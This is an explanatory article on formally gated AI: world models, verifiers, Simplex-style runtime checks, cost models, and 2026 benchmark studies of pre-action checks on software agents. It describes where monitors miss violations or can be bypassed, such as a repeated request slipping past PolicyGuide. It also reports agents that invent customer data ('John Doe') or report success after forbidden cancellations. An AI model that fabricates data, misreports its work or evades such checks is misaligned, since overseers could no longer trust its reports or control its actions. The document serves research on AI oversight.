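# Competitiveness of formally gated AI and the pressure to make gatekeepers mandatory

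## What a gatekeeper does and what competitiveness means here

In AI safety, a gatekeeper is a system that lets an AI act only when a formal check shows that the action, or the policy behind it, meets a safety specification. (European competition law uses the same word in an unrelated sense, for large online platforms.) AI that can act only through a gatekeeper is called gated, and AI that acts without one is ungated. The idea borrows from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to show through analysis as well as testing that a dangerous failure is rare enough. Part of its appeal is that the AI can be a neural network nobody understands, as long as its outputs pass the check. The worry is that checking costs money, takes time and rules out some useful work, so developers and customers may prefer ungated AI.

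### World model, specification and verifier

The usual account of the parts comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper defines "guaranteed safe AI" as any AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee, and builds that guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

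The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For an electricity grid, it would contain the equations of power flow and some account of demand, weather and equipment faults. It can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, and it should err on the pessimistic side where the modellers are unsure. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. Nobody can write one by hand for the world economy or for the people who talk to a chatbot, and in those cases Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning to produce most of the model.

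The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, often an upper bound on the probability of harm. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first plan of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the example of bounding the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt had the AI done nothing. For a power grid, the specification can be simpler, such as a minimum voltage or a number of minutes of backup power, the two examples in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025). "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise, and a convenient proxy for harm may stop matching real harm once a capable system optimises against it.

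The verifier is the program that checks whether the specification holds, given the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated attempts to provoke failures are level 4. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. At level 8, the verifier searches the possible cases with a known bound on how much it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero. The best verifiers produce a proof certificate, which is evidence that a small, trusted program can check quickly, however hard it was to find. The checking program can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. An untrusted AI can therefore do the long search for a proof without anyone having to trust that its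 result is correct.

All of this holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on the effect of model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

### One action on a power grid

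Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, built a small gate in a grid simulator. The controller is a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. At each step it receives the grid's state, s, which includes the loading of every transmission line (the power on the line as a fraction of what it can carry without overheating). It then outputs a candidate action, a, which is either to disconnect one line or to do nothing.

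Nothing has happened on the grid yet. The gate first runs the simulator one step ahead, to the state f(s, a) that would follow, and reads off the predicted loading ρ of each line. It permits the action if

max ρ(f(s, a)) ≤ 0.98,

where the maximum runs over all the lines. Suppose the network's output is to disconnect a line whose power would then shift to a neighbour, and the simulation puts that neighbour at 1.05. The gate vetoes the command and substitutes "do nothing". Had the highest predicted loading been 0.91, the command would have gone through unchanged. The simulator is the world model here, the limit of 0.98 is the specification, and the comparison between the two is the verifier.

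Malik then forced line outages on a small test grid and ran each controller for up to 200 steps. The ungated network kept the grid running for about 50 steps on average. With the gate, it kept the grid running for 158 steps, with about 24 vetoes per run. A redesigned controller, in which the network chose broader goals and the gate screened the resulting actions, completed all 200 steps with one veto in every four runs. The gate mattered far less on a much larger simulated grid, where the ungated network also completed every run. Its peak loading was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the redesigned and gated version.

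This check is a simulation and falls well short of a proof. In the outage runs, the ordinary network with the gate still reached an average peak loading of 1.14, above the limit the gate enforces. This is probably because the check looks only one step ahead and leaves out the next disturbance, and because "do nothing" is a poor fallback when an outage has already overloaded a line. A full gatekeeper would need a certificate that covers more. Dalrymple describes it as a statement that whenever some condition holds at one time, the probability of some outcome at a later time lies within a stated range. For the grid, that might mean a bound on the chance of any overload in the next hour, across every disturbance the world model allows.

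### Checks before deployment and checks on each action

Malik's gate makes a runtime check, which tests each action while the system runs. A static check tests the whole policy once, before deployment. Guaranteed safe AI includes both. A static check must cover every situation the policy might meet, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. A runtime check covers only the current situation, but it must finish before the action is due. Developers pay for a static check on each new version of a system, while operators pay for a runtime check on each action.

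Designers would probably combine static proofs with runtime monitoring. Even after a static proof, a monitor can check for signs that the real grid no longer matches the world model the proof depends on. If it finds them, something must take over, because switching off the controller of a moving car or a live grid is dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest that the verifier clear the AI for only a limited period, after which operation stops or moves to a safe mode unless the AI passes again. The proof is easier when the period is shorter.

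### Why testing and AI review are different

Testing can prove that a problem exists, but passing every test provides little evidence about the cases nobody tried. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Long testing can support a reliability estimate, as when a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, but the estimate holds only while driving conditions resemble those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.

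Another common safeguard has a second language model review what the first one is about to do. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call this a neural guardrail. It makes bad actions less likely but cannot rule them out, because the reviewer's judgement is statistical. Using a better model also reduces bad actions without eliminating them. In their tests on customer-service tasks, replacing OpenAI's GPT-4o with the later GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a safety or security requirement from 52% to 20%. That is a large improvement, but hardly enough for a company that cannot tolerate a single leaked patient database.

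A formal check can be simple. In one benchmark, an AI airline agent could cancel a flight that the customer had already taken, because the rule against it existed only as an instruction in the model's prompt. A line of ordinary code in the booking system that compares the flight's date with today's would make that cancellation impossible, whatever the model's output. Such a check is far easier to produce than a machine-checked proof about a power grid, and much of the disagreement over whether gates are practical arises because people have different kinds of checks in mind.

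### Cost, speed and range

AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* separates competitiveness into performance, cost and date. It rates one safety proposal, training AI to have human values, as very strong on performance, fairly good on cost and weak on date. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* makes a similar division into lost performance, development expense and time to deployment. For gates, the most useful categories are cost per task, speed, and the range of tasks the AI can do at all.

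Cost per task includes the computation for each check and a share of the labour that went into the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that share to shrink because a good specification and verifier would work for many AI systems, whereas developers have to repeat thorough testing for each new one. This seems right for a specification such as a voltage limit, but it is less clear for world models, which go out of date. ARIA's own list of grid tasks, for example, includes updating network models as households install solar panels.

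Speed covers the delay before each action and the months of preparation before a system goes into use. A ten-second check is harmless for planning tomorrow's power generation but too slow for responding to a fault within milliseconds.

Range is the least familiar of the three and may matter most. A gate can admit only work that has a written specification and for which the verifier can find evidence. Specifications are already a bottleneck. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 25% to 34% of language-model translations from plain English into a formal planning language kept the right meaning. More encouragingly, Hong and colleagues found that simple rules and other formal mechanisms could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks, but those benchmarks concern agents with narrow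 jobs and written policies. Of the 80 agent safety benchmarks they reviewed, 85% stated no requirement precise enough to verify.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that a gatekeeper that relies on checkable evidence cannot admit every safe program and refuse every unsafe one. For example, suppose a program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would require proving the conjecture, which no one has done. A time limit on the program makes the question decidable, but in the worst case the checker must run for about as long as the program would. The limit matters less in practice than the theorem suggests, because simulations on 2.2 million random programs showed that the difficulty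 comes from adversarial cases and seldom from typical ones. Still, a gate will always refuse some safe work. At best, it can use a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

The safe success rate, which is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly without breaking the safety rules, captures much of this trade-off. An agent whose gate refuses everything scores zero, and so does an ungated agent that finishes every task by breaking the rules.

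Whether gated AI is competitive also depends on what it competes with. In office software it has to beat ungated AI that people already use, but on a power grid it may be competing with a control room that has no such AI. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, which worked on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, says system operators have not adopted AI controllers of this type because the controllers lack safety guarantees. According to Dalrymple, Britain's grid operator spends over £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand, so even a slow and expensive gated controller might save more than it costs.

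### ARIA's three objections

The largest test of these ideas so far is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple, its first director, designed it in 2024 to answer three objections. The first is that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. The second is that, even with a specification, training AI that provably meets it would not be economically competitive. The third is that, even if such AI existed, the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. ARIA planned to answer these with modelling tools for experts who are not mathematicians, a certified controller that outperformed uncertified ones in simulation, and a working deployment in a real organisation. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in 2025, and Nora Ammann's revised *Safeguarded AI* plan of May 2026 redirected the programme towards societal resilience,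 starting with cybersecurity.

### A safeguard for a few fields or a general mandate

Gatekeepers may remain a safeguard in a few fields. ARIA's criteria for early applications suggest which ones: experts already understand the system, its behaviour is predictable enough to model, unreliability is what holds AI back, and there is an existing controller to compare with. Grid balancing fits these criteria well, but a general office assistant does not, because its environment includes whatever its users ask for.

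The other outcome is a mandate, a legal duty to use a gatekeeper for a class of systems or actions, which then spreads across sectors and countries. If it spread far enough, it would become a de facto licence, an approval that systems need in practice to operate, even though no law calls it a licence. Competitiveness affects this outcome too. Firms will adopt a gate without any law if it pays for itself, but if it is expensive, each firm has a reason to avoid it unless its rivals must bear the same expense. Calls for a mandate are strongest in that second case, and so is the resistance to them.

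Mixtures are possible and perhaps more likely than either extreme. A country could require gates for grid control but not for coding assistants, or only for particular actions, such as large payments. Dalrymple and colleagues would instead require developers to demonstrate a safety guarantee for any system above some threshold of risk or capability, whatever the sector.

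## How checking adds cost and delay to each action

A firm that isn't legally required to use a gate will weigh the accidents the gate prevents against the cost of building and running it. Those costs come at different times.

| Cost | When the firm first pays | When it pays again |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Before the AI can run | When the modelled system changes |
| Safety specification | Before the AI can run | When people change their minds about acceptable risk |
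| Proof search (static check) | Before deployment | For every new version of the AI |
| Runtime check | On the first action | On every action |
| Safe actions refused | On the first refusal | On every refusal |
| Upkeep | When the model first drifts from reality | For as long as the system runs |

### What each cost consists of

Much of the expense of a world model is human review, because an error in the model passes into every proof that relies on it. In the 2024 plan for ARIA's programme, Dalrymple wanted AI systems to draft parts of the model from scientific papers, spreadsheets and engineering drawings. People would still review every change before it entered the shared version, as software teams review code, so cheaper drafting would lower only part of the expense.

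A specification can be as short as one line, such as a voltage limit, but somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under Dalrymple's plan, the affected groups would deliberate over this and then approve or reject each new deployment, so a firm would need approval every time even if it wrote the specification only once.

A static proof covers one neural network, so retraining the network voids the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that strong guarantees of even fairly simple properties of ordinary software are very burdensome to produce because the work needs rare specialists, although AI is now reducing that burden. The network may also have to change before anyone can prove much about it. Dalrymple proposed retraining a large model, and probably compressing it, until a verifier could handle the result. Compression could also make the network less capable.

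Refusals come from caution in the specification and the model. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety, so they also rule out some harmless actions. In Malik's grid controller, for example, the gate blocks an action that would load a line to 0.99 of its capacity because the limit is 0.98, even though nothing would overheat. A wider margin protects against larger errors in the model but makes the gate block useful work more often.

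When monitoring shows that the world model no longer matches reality, engineers have to correct the model, get the correction approved and search for a new proof. Until they finish, the system may have to run on its backup controller, which is safe but does less.

### Reusing models and specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that reuse could spread the large early costs over many AI systems. Their co-author Nora Ammann argued in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that teams can also improve a world model and specification as they reuse them. By contrast, she said, developers have to adjust and rerun their tests for each new AI model.

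A made-up example shows when reusing a world model and specification saves money. Suppose building them costs 20, verifying each new AI version costs 1, and thoroughly testing each version instead costs 5. After five versions, both approaches have cost 25, and from the sixth onwards the gate is cheaper. If the world changes so much that engineers must rebuild the model after every four versions, the gate never becomes cheaper, because each cycle costs 24, compared with 20 for testing.

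So the argument depends on the world model outlasting several generations of AI, which is plausible for the physics of a power grid but much less so for online shopping. It also assumes that the gate replaces some testing. Ammann wants to use tests as well as proofs, which would reduce the saving. Ben Goldhaber, her co-author and fellow guest, agreed with critics that even a single field would take a massive effort.

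Reuse works best when the gate needs no proof about the AI. A runtime check on actions needs no such proof, because the same check applies whichever AI proposes the action. However, the check has to finish in time.

### A gate that works to a deadline

Engineers have long handled untrusted controllers with a design called Simplex. It pairs a powerful but unverified controller with a simple backup proved safe in advance, and a decision module switches to the backup when danger is near. That proof is difficult when the system has complicated dynamics. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed the need for an advance proof. Their decision module checks each backup plan while the system runs, so the controller that writes the plans can be a neural network and may even be faulty.

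1. The AI proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller drafts a plan that starts with this command and ends in a state where the system can safely remain. A car might carry out the command, then pull over and stop.
3. The decision module runs the whole plan through the world model. If sensor readings or outside disturbances are uncertain, it computes all the states the system could reach.
4. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it in place of the old plan and sends the AI's command to the machine.
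5. If the plan fails, or time runs out before the check is complete, the module discards it and sends the next command from the safe plan it already holds.

The AI regains control as soon as one of its later proposals passes.

The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a safe plan, such as robots standing still, and the module only replaces one safe plan with another, so the system always has a safe plan to follow, whatever the AI and the backup controller produce. The guarantee depends on an accurate world model and a correct decision module. Malik's gate, which always fell back on doing nothing, lacked this protection.

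In this design, the machine never waits for the verifier, because a late result has the same effect as a rejection. Slow checks instead worsen performance, because the system spends more time following backup plans.

How much performance suffers depends on how often the module intervenes. If it rejected every proposal, the system would stay safe but the AI would contribute nothing. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the AI keeps control at every step if each of its commands leaves a safe way out, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. Real components meet these conditions only approximately. In a simulation of twelve robots crossing a circle to the opposite side, the module rejected ten proposals, but every robot reached its target. The closest any two robots came to each other was 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of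 1.7.

A good gate can also interfere less than a cruder safety system. Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of F-16s on crossing paths, with neural networks issuing turn instructions to avoid collisions. When the networks were used directly, two aircraft in a group of three passed within 175 feet of each other. In a group of four, the networks kept the aircraft farther apart than necessary, at least 5,342 feet. With the black-box design and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approaches were 1,602 feet in the group of three and 1,600 feet in the group of four, and the aircraft in the group of four stayed much nearer to their direct routes.

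The checks were fast enough for these tasks. With seven robots and 300 milliseconds between commands, a check that allowed for disturbances took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. The aircraft checks needed more computation. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers chose a new manoeuvre every two seconds. In those two seconds, the laptop could simulate the next 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about the next seven seconds for fifteen aircraft simulated in turn. More processors would allow longer simulations but would cost more.

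Engineers can also move some of the work to the design stage by computing a region of states from which a controller can always recover. The runtime check then takes almost no computation, but a region that has to hold in every situation is small and causes needless refusals. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a compromise for a vehicle that must stay within a metre of its path. Engineers analyse each controller beforehand, and the gate constructs the safe region for the current situation at runtime. Constructing the region took 0.028 milliseconds on average, with 50 milliseconds between commands. The slowest case took 4.13 milliseconds, nearly 150 times the average. That still fits between commands, but a gate with a deadline has to allow for its slowest checks, so average figures understate the time it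 needs.

Simplex remains a common starting point. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, bases its runtime safeguards on Simplex because complete verification of realistic learning systems is not yet feasible. The design needs a safe state to retreat to. For example, a car can stop at the roadside, a drone can land, and aircraft can fly in separate circles until people intervene.

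The safe state for a software agent is often to do nothing, since a payment can usually wait an hour. Waiting for a check protects people from the action but slows the agent, and some operators will not accept that delay for every action. When a check is late, *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a design for overseeing AI agents, blocks a high-risk action and sends it for audit, but it may let a lower-risk action through if it logs the action and alerts someone. Repeated timeouts switch the whole deployment into a restricted mode. For lower-risk actions, the operator gives up the guarantee of a check before the action when the verifier is overloaded, so it matters a lot who decides which actions count as lower-risk.

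### When a gate pays for itself

A simple formula brings these costs together. An operator's expected gain from gating one task, compared with doing the same task ungated, is

(p0 − p1)·h·L − v·(1 − s·d) − c·(k − 1) − F/N.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p0 and p1 are the probabilities of an accident without and with the gate.
- L is the harm an accident causes, and h is the share of that harm the operator pays for.
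- v is the value of the task to the operator.
- s is the share of successful tasks that remain successful under the gate, and d is the share of their value that survives the delay.
- c is the computing cost of the ungated task, and the gate multiplies it by k.
- F is the fixed cost of the gate, and N is the number of tasks that share it.

The term (p0 − p1)·h·L is the part of the avoided harm that the operator would have paid for. The other terms are the value lost to refusals and delay, the extra computation, and the task's share of the fixed costs. Even with a perfect proof, p1 is above zero because the world model may be wrong.

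In an illustrative case, p0 = 1%, p1 = 0.1%, v = 10, s = 0.95, d = 1, c = 1, k = 2.4 and F/N = 1. The gate then costs 2.9 per task: 0.5 from refusals, 1.4 from extra computation and 1 from each task's share of fixed costs. It reduces accident risk by 0.9 percentage points, so it is worth its cost when h·L exceeds 2.9/0.009, or about 322.

Suppose an accident does harm worth 1,000. The table gives the expected profit per task for operators who pay for different shares of that harm. The bottom row is also the result for society if v and the costs capture everything else that matters.

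| Share of harm paid | Profit ungated | Profit gated | Gain from gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0 | 5.9 | −1.1 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 5.6 | +1.6 |
| 100% | −1.0 | 5.1 | +6.1 |

An operator who bears 20% of the harm refuses the gate, and one who bears 50% adopts it, though society gains 6.1 from the gate in both cases. The operator who bears 20% profits more from running the task ungated, even though the ungated task does more harm than good overall. Harm that the operator doesn't bear is a standard reason for regulation.

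The result is sensitive to several of these numbers. If the gate preserves only half of the successful tasks, the threshold for h·L rises from 322 to about 822. This could well happen with software agents. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah and Sah, 2026) found that agents under runtime checks completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. Upkeep affects N, the number of tasks done before the model needs replacing. If changes in the world cut N to a tenth of its value, F/N rises to 10 and the threshold to about 1,322. With harm of 1,000, the gate would then be a bad investment even for an operator who paid for all of the harm.

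The case for gates also weakens if ungated AI becomes more reliable. If its accident rate fell from 1% to 0.2% and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise to 2,900. Gates would then make sense mainly where a single accident would cause an extremely large loss. But more capable AI may take on more dangerous work, which would raise L.

### When the first offer wins

The example set d at 1, which assumes that delay carries no penalty. That assumption is reasonable for much of the work supporters have in mind. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still names clinical trial design and supply chain management among the suitable fields, and a trial that takes months to plan loses little from a day of checking. Delay matters far more when buyers accept the first adequate offer.

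AI buyers may behave this way. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents order meals and hire contractors by negotiating with other agents that represent the businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, and usually almost never chose the third. A business gained more by answering faster than by improving its offer.

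Even the mildest of these results would reverse the decision in the example. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose contractors, first proposals won 60% of the time and third proposals 13.3%. A seller that fell from first to third because of its gate would keep about 22% of its sales, so d would be 0.22. The operator who bears half the harm would then lose about 5.8 from gating instead of gaining 1.6. If buyers always take the first proposal and the gate always makes the seller late, d is 0 and the threshold for h·L rises to about 1,378.

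The length of the check matters only in relation to how much the sellers' response times vary. Suppose two identical sellers each take a random time between zero and one second to reply, with every time equally likely, and the first reply wins. If one of them adds a check lasting δ seconds, its chance of winning falls from 1/2 to (1 − δ)²/2, so

d = (1 − δ)².

A 2-millisecond check barely lowers d, to 0.996. A half-second check lowers it to 0.25, and a one-second check lowers it to zero. The operator who bears half the harm drops the gate if the check takes longer than about 90 milliseconds, because d then falls below about 0.83.

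As sellers compete on speed, the same check loses them more sales. If both sellers speed up until their replies take between zero and 0.1 seconds, a 90-millisecond check leaves d at 0.01, so the seller loses 99% of its sales even though the verifier is no slower than before. With each further gain in speed, d moves towards zero for any check of fixed length, and the longest check a seller can run without losing too many sales gets shorter.

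It is unclear how common such markets will be. The models in the *Magentic Marketplace* experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may wait and compare offers. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models a series of hotel choices with the options side by side. Of these, 23 responded to the options instead of nearly always taking the one listed first, and the five exceptions were small, weak models. But the options all arrived together, so *PriceBench* tested the effect of list order, not response time. These effects can differ, since leading models in *Magentic Marketplace* ignored the order of search results but still took the first proposal they received. A platform could remove much of the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a few seconds before showing any of them.

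The loss also depends on what rivals do. When a gated seller is late, the customer buys a meal from somebody else, so most of the value the seller loses goes to a competitor and isn't lost to society. If every seller ran the same check, they would still respond in the same order and keep their shares of the sales, so most of a gated seller's loss comes from adopting the gate alone.

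## Measured effects of pre-action checks on software agents

In 2026, several research groups measured how checks change the safety, success and cost of software agents. These agents are language models that act by calling tools, such as a booking system's function for canceling flights. Most of the groups used τ-bench or its successor, τ²-bench. In both benchmarks, a simulated customer asks for help, and the agent reads and changes records in a company's database while following a written policy. A task counts as solved if the database ends up in the right state, and τ²-bench also evaluates what the agent told the customer.

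In one study, pre-action checks multiplied the computation required but barely improved safety, while in others they made agents both safer and more successful.

### Low safe success with and without a gate

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah, Srivastava and Jordan, March 2026) tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 conversations on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. In the simplest arrangement, the model's actions took effect at once. In the gated arrangement, the model planned each step, proposed an action and then checked its own proposal against the company's rules. If it rejected the proposal, it was shown the reason and could try again. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal took effect anyway.

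| Model and tasks | Solved, ungated | Solved, gated | Solved safely, ungated | Solved safely, gated | Tokens used, gated vs ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0× |

Rates of safe success were just as low or lower without the gate, so the low rates are not evidence that the gate did harm. Overall success was also roughly the same with and without it. The gate increased cost, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that language models process and that providers charge for. This increase overstates the cost of checking, because the gated agent also had a planning step that a gate does not need.

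In the retail conversations with GPT-OSS-20B, the reviewer stopped 94.1% of the non-compliant actions it could have stopped, according to Sah and colleagues. Yet almost no conversation ended safely. Agents rarely found a permitted way to finish after a block, and the reviewer seldom caught them when they invented data as a shortcut. In one ungated conversation, the customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up an account for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup worked, and the benchmark counted the task as solved. An audit script found invented or unsupported data in 93.7% of the model's retail conversations, gated and ungated together. The reviewer probably did not recognise most of these inventions as violations, because its high interception rate would otherwise be hard to explain.

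Sah and colleagues also raised the turn limit for retail conversations from 30 to 80, but the agent did not solve more tasks. The study is good evidence that a small model reviewing itself adds overhead and little safety, but much weaker evidence about a reliable gate around a capable agent.

### When a block helps the agent finish

Blocking a forbidden action can raise an agent's success rate if the action would have ruined the task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, showed this on the τ²-bench airline tasks, where the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent sees no error and reports success, but the database is now wrong. With GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

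Their remedy was four short checks written in ordinary code. One looks up the reservation and blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flight status allow it. The others check baggage changes, stop the agent from altering the number of passengers, and stop it from changing a record it has not read. None calls a language model, so they cost almost nothing to run. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 attempts in each condition, and a repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

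Nearly all of the benefit came from the cancellation check, which blocked 161 actions in the audit, all correctly. Checks written in code apply their rules consistently, but people still have to write the rules correctly. The baggage check was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks.

The gain also depended on how many forbidden requests the underlying software let through. Retail tools in the same benchmark already reject many of them, and adding a set of gates there lowered success from 62.5% to 57.8% on eight tasks. That difference could be chance, and it came largely from a bug in one gate. A company could get much of the airline benefit by building the cancellation rule into its booking system.

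*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) used a language model as the checker. The checker reads the whole conversation before each database change, then allows the change or blocks it and names the missing step, such as asking the customer to confirm. The share of airline tasks solved in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the gain came from requests the agent should have refused, which make up 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In retail, where only 7 of 114 tasks call for a refusal, the gain was about one percentage point. Real customers probably ask for forbidden things less often than the simulated airline passengers do, so firms would likely see less benefit per conversation than the airline results suggest.

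The largest gains came from a system that checks a whole plan before the agent starts, described in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026). The agent writes its plan in a small programming language, with branches for what it might find along the way. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the policy. If the proof fails, the agent gets the reason and revises the plan, up to eight times. During the task, a separate monitor checks each action, because the agent may stray from its plan or the proof may be incomplete.

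With Claude Opus 4.6, safe success rose from 52% to 88% on the airline tasks and from 46.5% to 90.4% on the retail tasks. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, it rose from 34% to 60% on the airline tasks and from 20.2% to 35.1% on the retail tasks. No gated run broke a rule, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the monitor enforced the same formulas that defined a violation, and He and colleagues corrected and added some of them while auditing the results.

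They also repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller budget of three revisions. The gated agent's safe success rate averaged 50.8%, compared with 35.2% for the ungated agent and 48.0% for AgentSpec, a simpler monitor that checks actions against rules but does not verify a plan. The gate's advantage over no gate therefore looks reliable, at least for this model, but its advantage over AgentSpec may be small.

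The gate also reduced the number of tasks the agent finished. He and colleagues tested 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark that involves files, documents and a command line. The ungated Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of them but broke a rule in most of those cases, so it completed only 11.6% safely. With the gate, it completed 18.6%, all safely. An operator who cares about the rules would prefer the gated agent, but one who counts only finished tasks would see output fall by more than a third.

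### Guiding the agent to a permitted route

When a gate only rejects actions, the agent has to guess what went wrong. The PolicyGuard experiments included ToolGuard, code checks that can read the proposed action and the database but not the conversation. ToolGuard blocked between 71% and 79% of attempted changes. It raised the share of tasks GPT-5.4 solved in all four attempts from 46% to 52%, but lowered that share from 72% to 58% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 44% for Gemini. Its fixed error messages often led agents to retry blindly.

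These code checks lacked information they needed to enforce the policy. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. A booking request looks the same whether or not the customer has agreed to the price, so a check that receives only the request will get one of the two cases wrong. With one version of their own language-model checker, the agent solved 26% of attempts at tasks that required a change to the database. When they hid the conversation from that checker, the agent failed every such task.

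Some rules apply long before the agent tries to change anything. More than half of the requirements in the τ²-bench telecom policy concern the order of steps, such as diagnosing a phone fault before telling the customer how to fix it. PolicyGuard, which runs when the agent proposes a change, raised the share of telecom tasks solved in all four attempts only from 19% to 20%. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) turned the policy into a flowchart and had a separate model track the agent's position in it after every customer message and give the agent the next step. This raised the share to 61%.

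The flowchart helped much less without the outside tracker. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, the plain agent solved 25% in all four attempts, an agent with the flowchart in its instructions but no tracker solved 32.5%, and the agent with the tracker solved 67.5%. The improvement on retail tasks, where few rules concern the order of steps, was too small to distinguish from chance.

PolicyGuide is more a guide than a gatekeeper, though, because it blocks an unauthorised change only once. If the agent ignores the advice and immediately repeats the request, the change goes through. Soteria gives similar guidance but keeps its monitor in force. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent can look for an alternative in the remaining steps of its plan.

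He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, safe success was 44% with an unverified plan. It rose to 46% when the plan was formally verified, to 50% after they added a library of reusable sub-plans, and to 60% after they added a runtime monitor that checks each action. With Gemini 3 Flash, verification alone added nothing, and the monitor raised safe success from 38% to 62%. In these tests, formal verification contributed less than the monitor.

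Proofs about plans can still cover required steps that an action check cannot enforce in time. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can block a bad write but cannot make the agent read the file afterward, whereas the verifier can reject a plan that omits this step.

### Code, solvers and language models as judges

Speed is a minor problem for formal checks on software agents. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts the rules and the agent's recorded actions into logical conditions and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether all the conditions can hold at once. The solver took 0.27 seconds on average. The whole process took 4.38 seconds, including 4.05 seconds for a language model to translate the written rules into logic. An operator could store and reuse that translation, which would cut the delay to well under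 a second.

The solver also caught more violations than a language model reading the same record. On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL flagged 69 of 72 violations and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the judge, caught 48 violations and wrongly flagged 5 harmless runs. AgentSpec, which checks one pending action at a time, caught 34 violations. Many of the violations involved a missing earlier step, so a judge had to connect actions that each looked harmless.

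Li and colleagues scored recorded runs and did not let agents continue after a block, so they did not measure how often agents would still complete their tasks. A false alarm on one run in ten could be a serious problem in practice. Some false alarms came from errors in translating the rules into logic. In one case, the written rule covered only bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an ordinary change to a single meeting. VIGIL also missed violations inside scripts because it detects that the agent ran a script but not what the script did.

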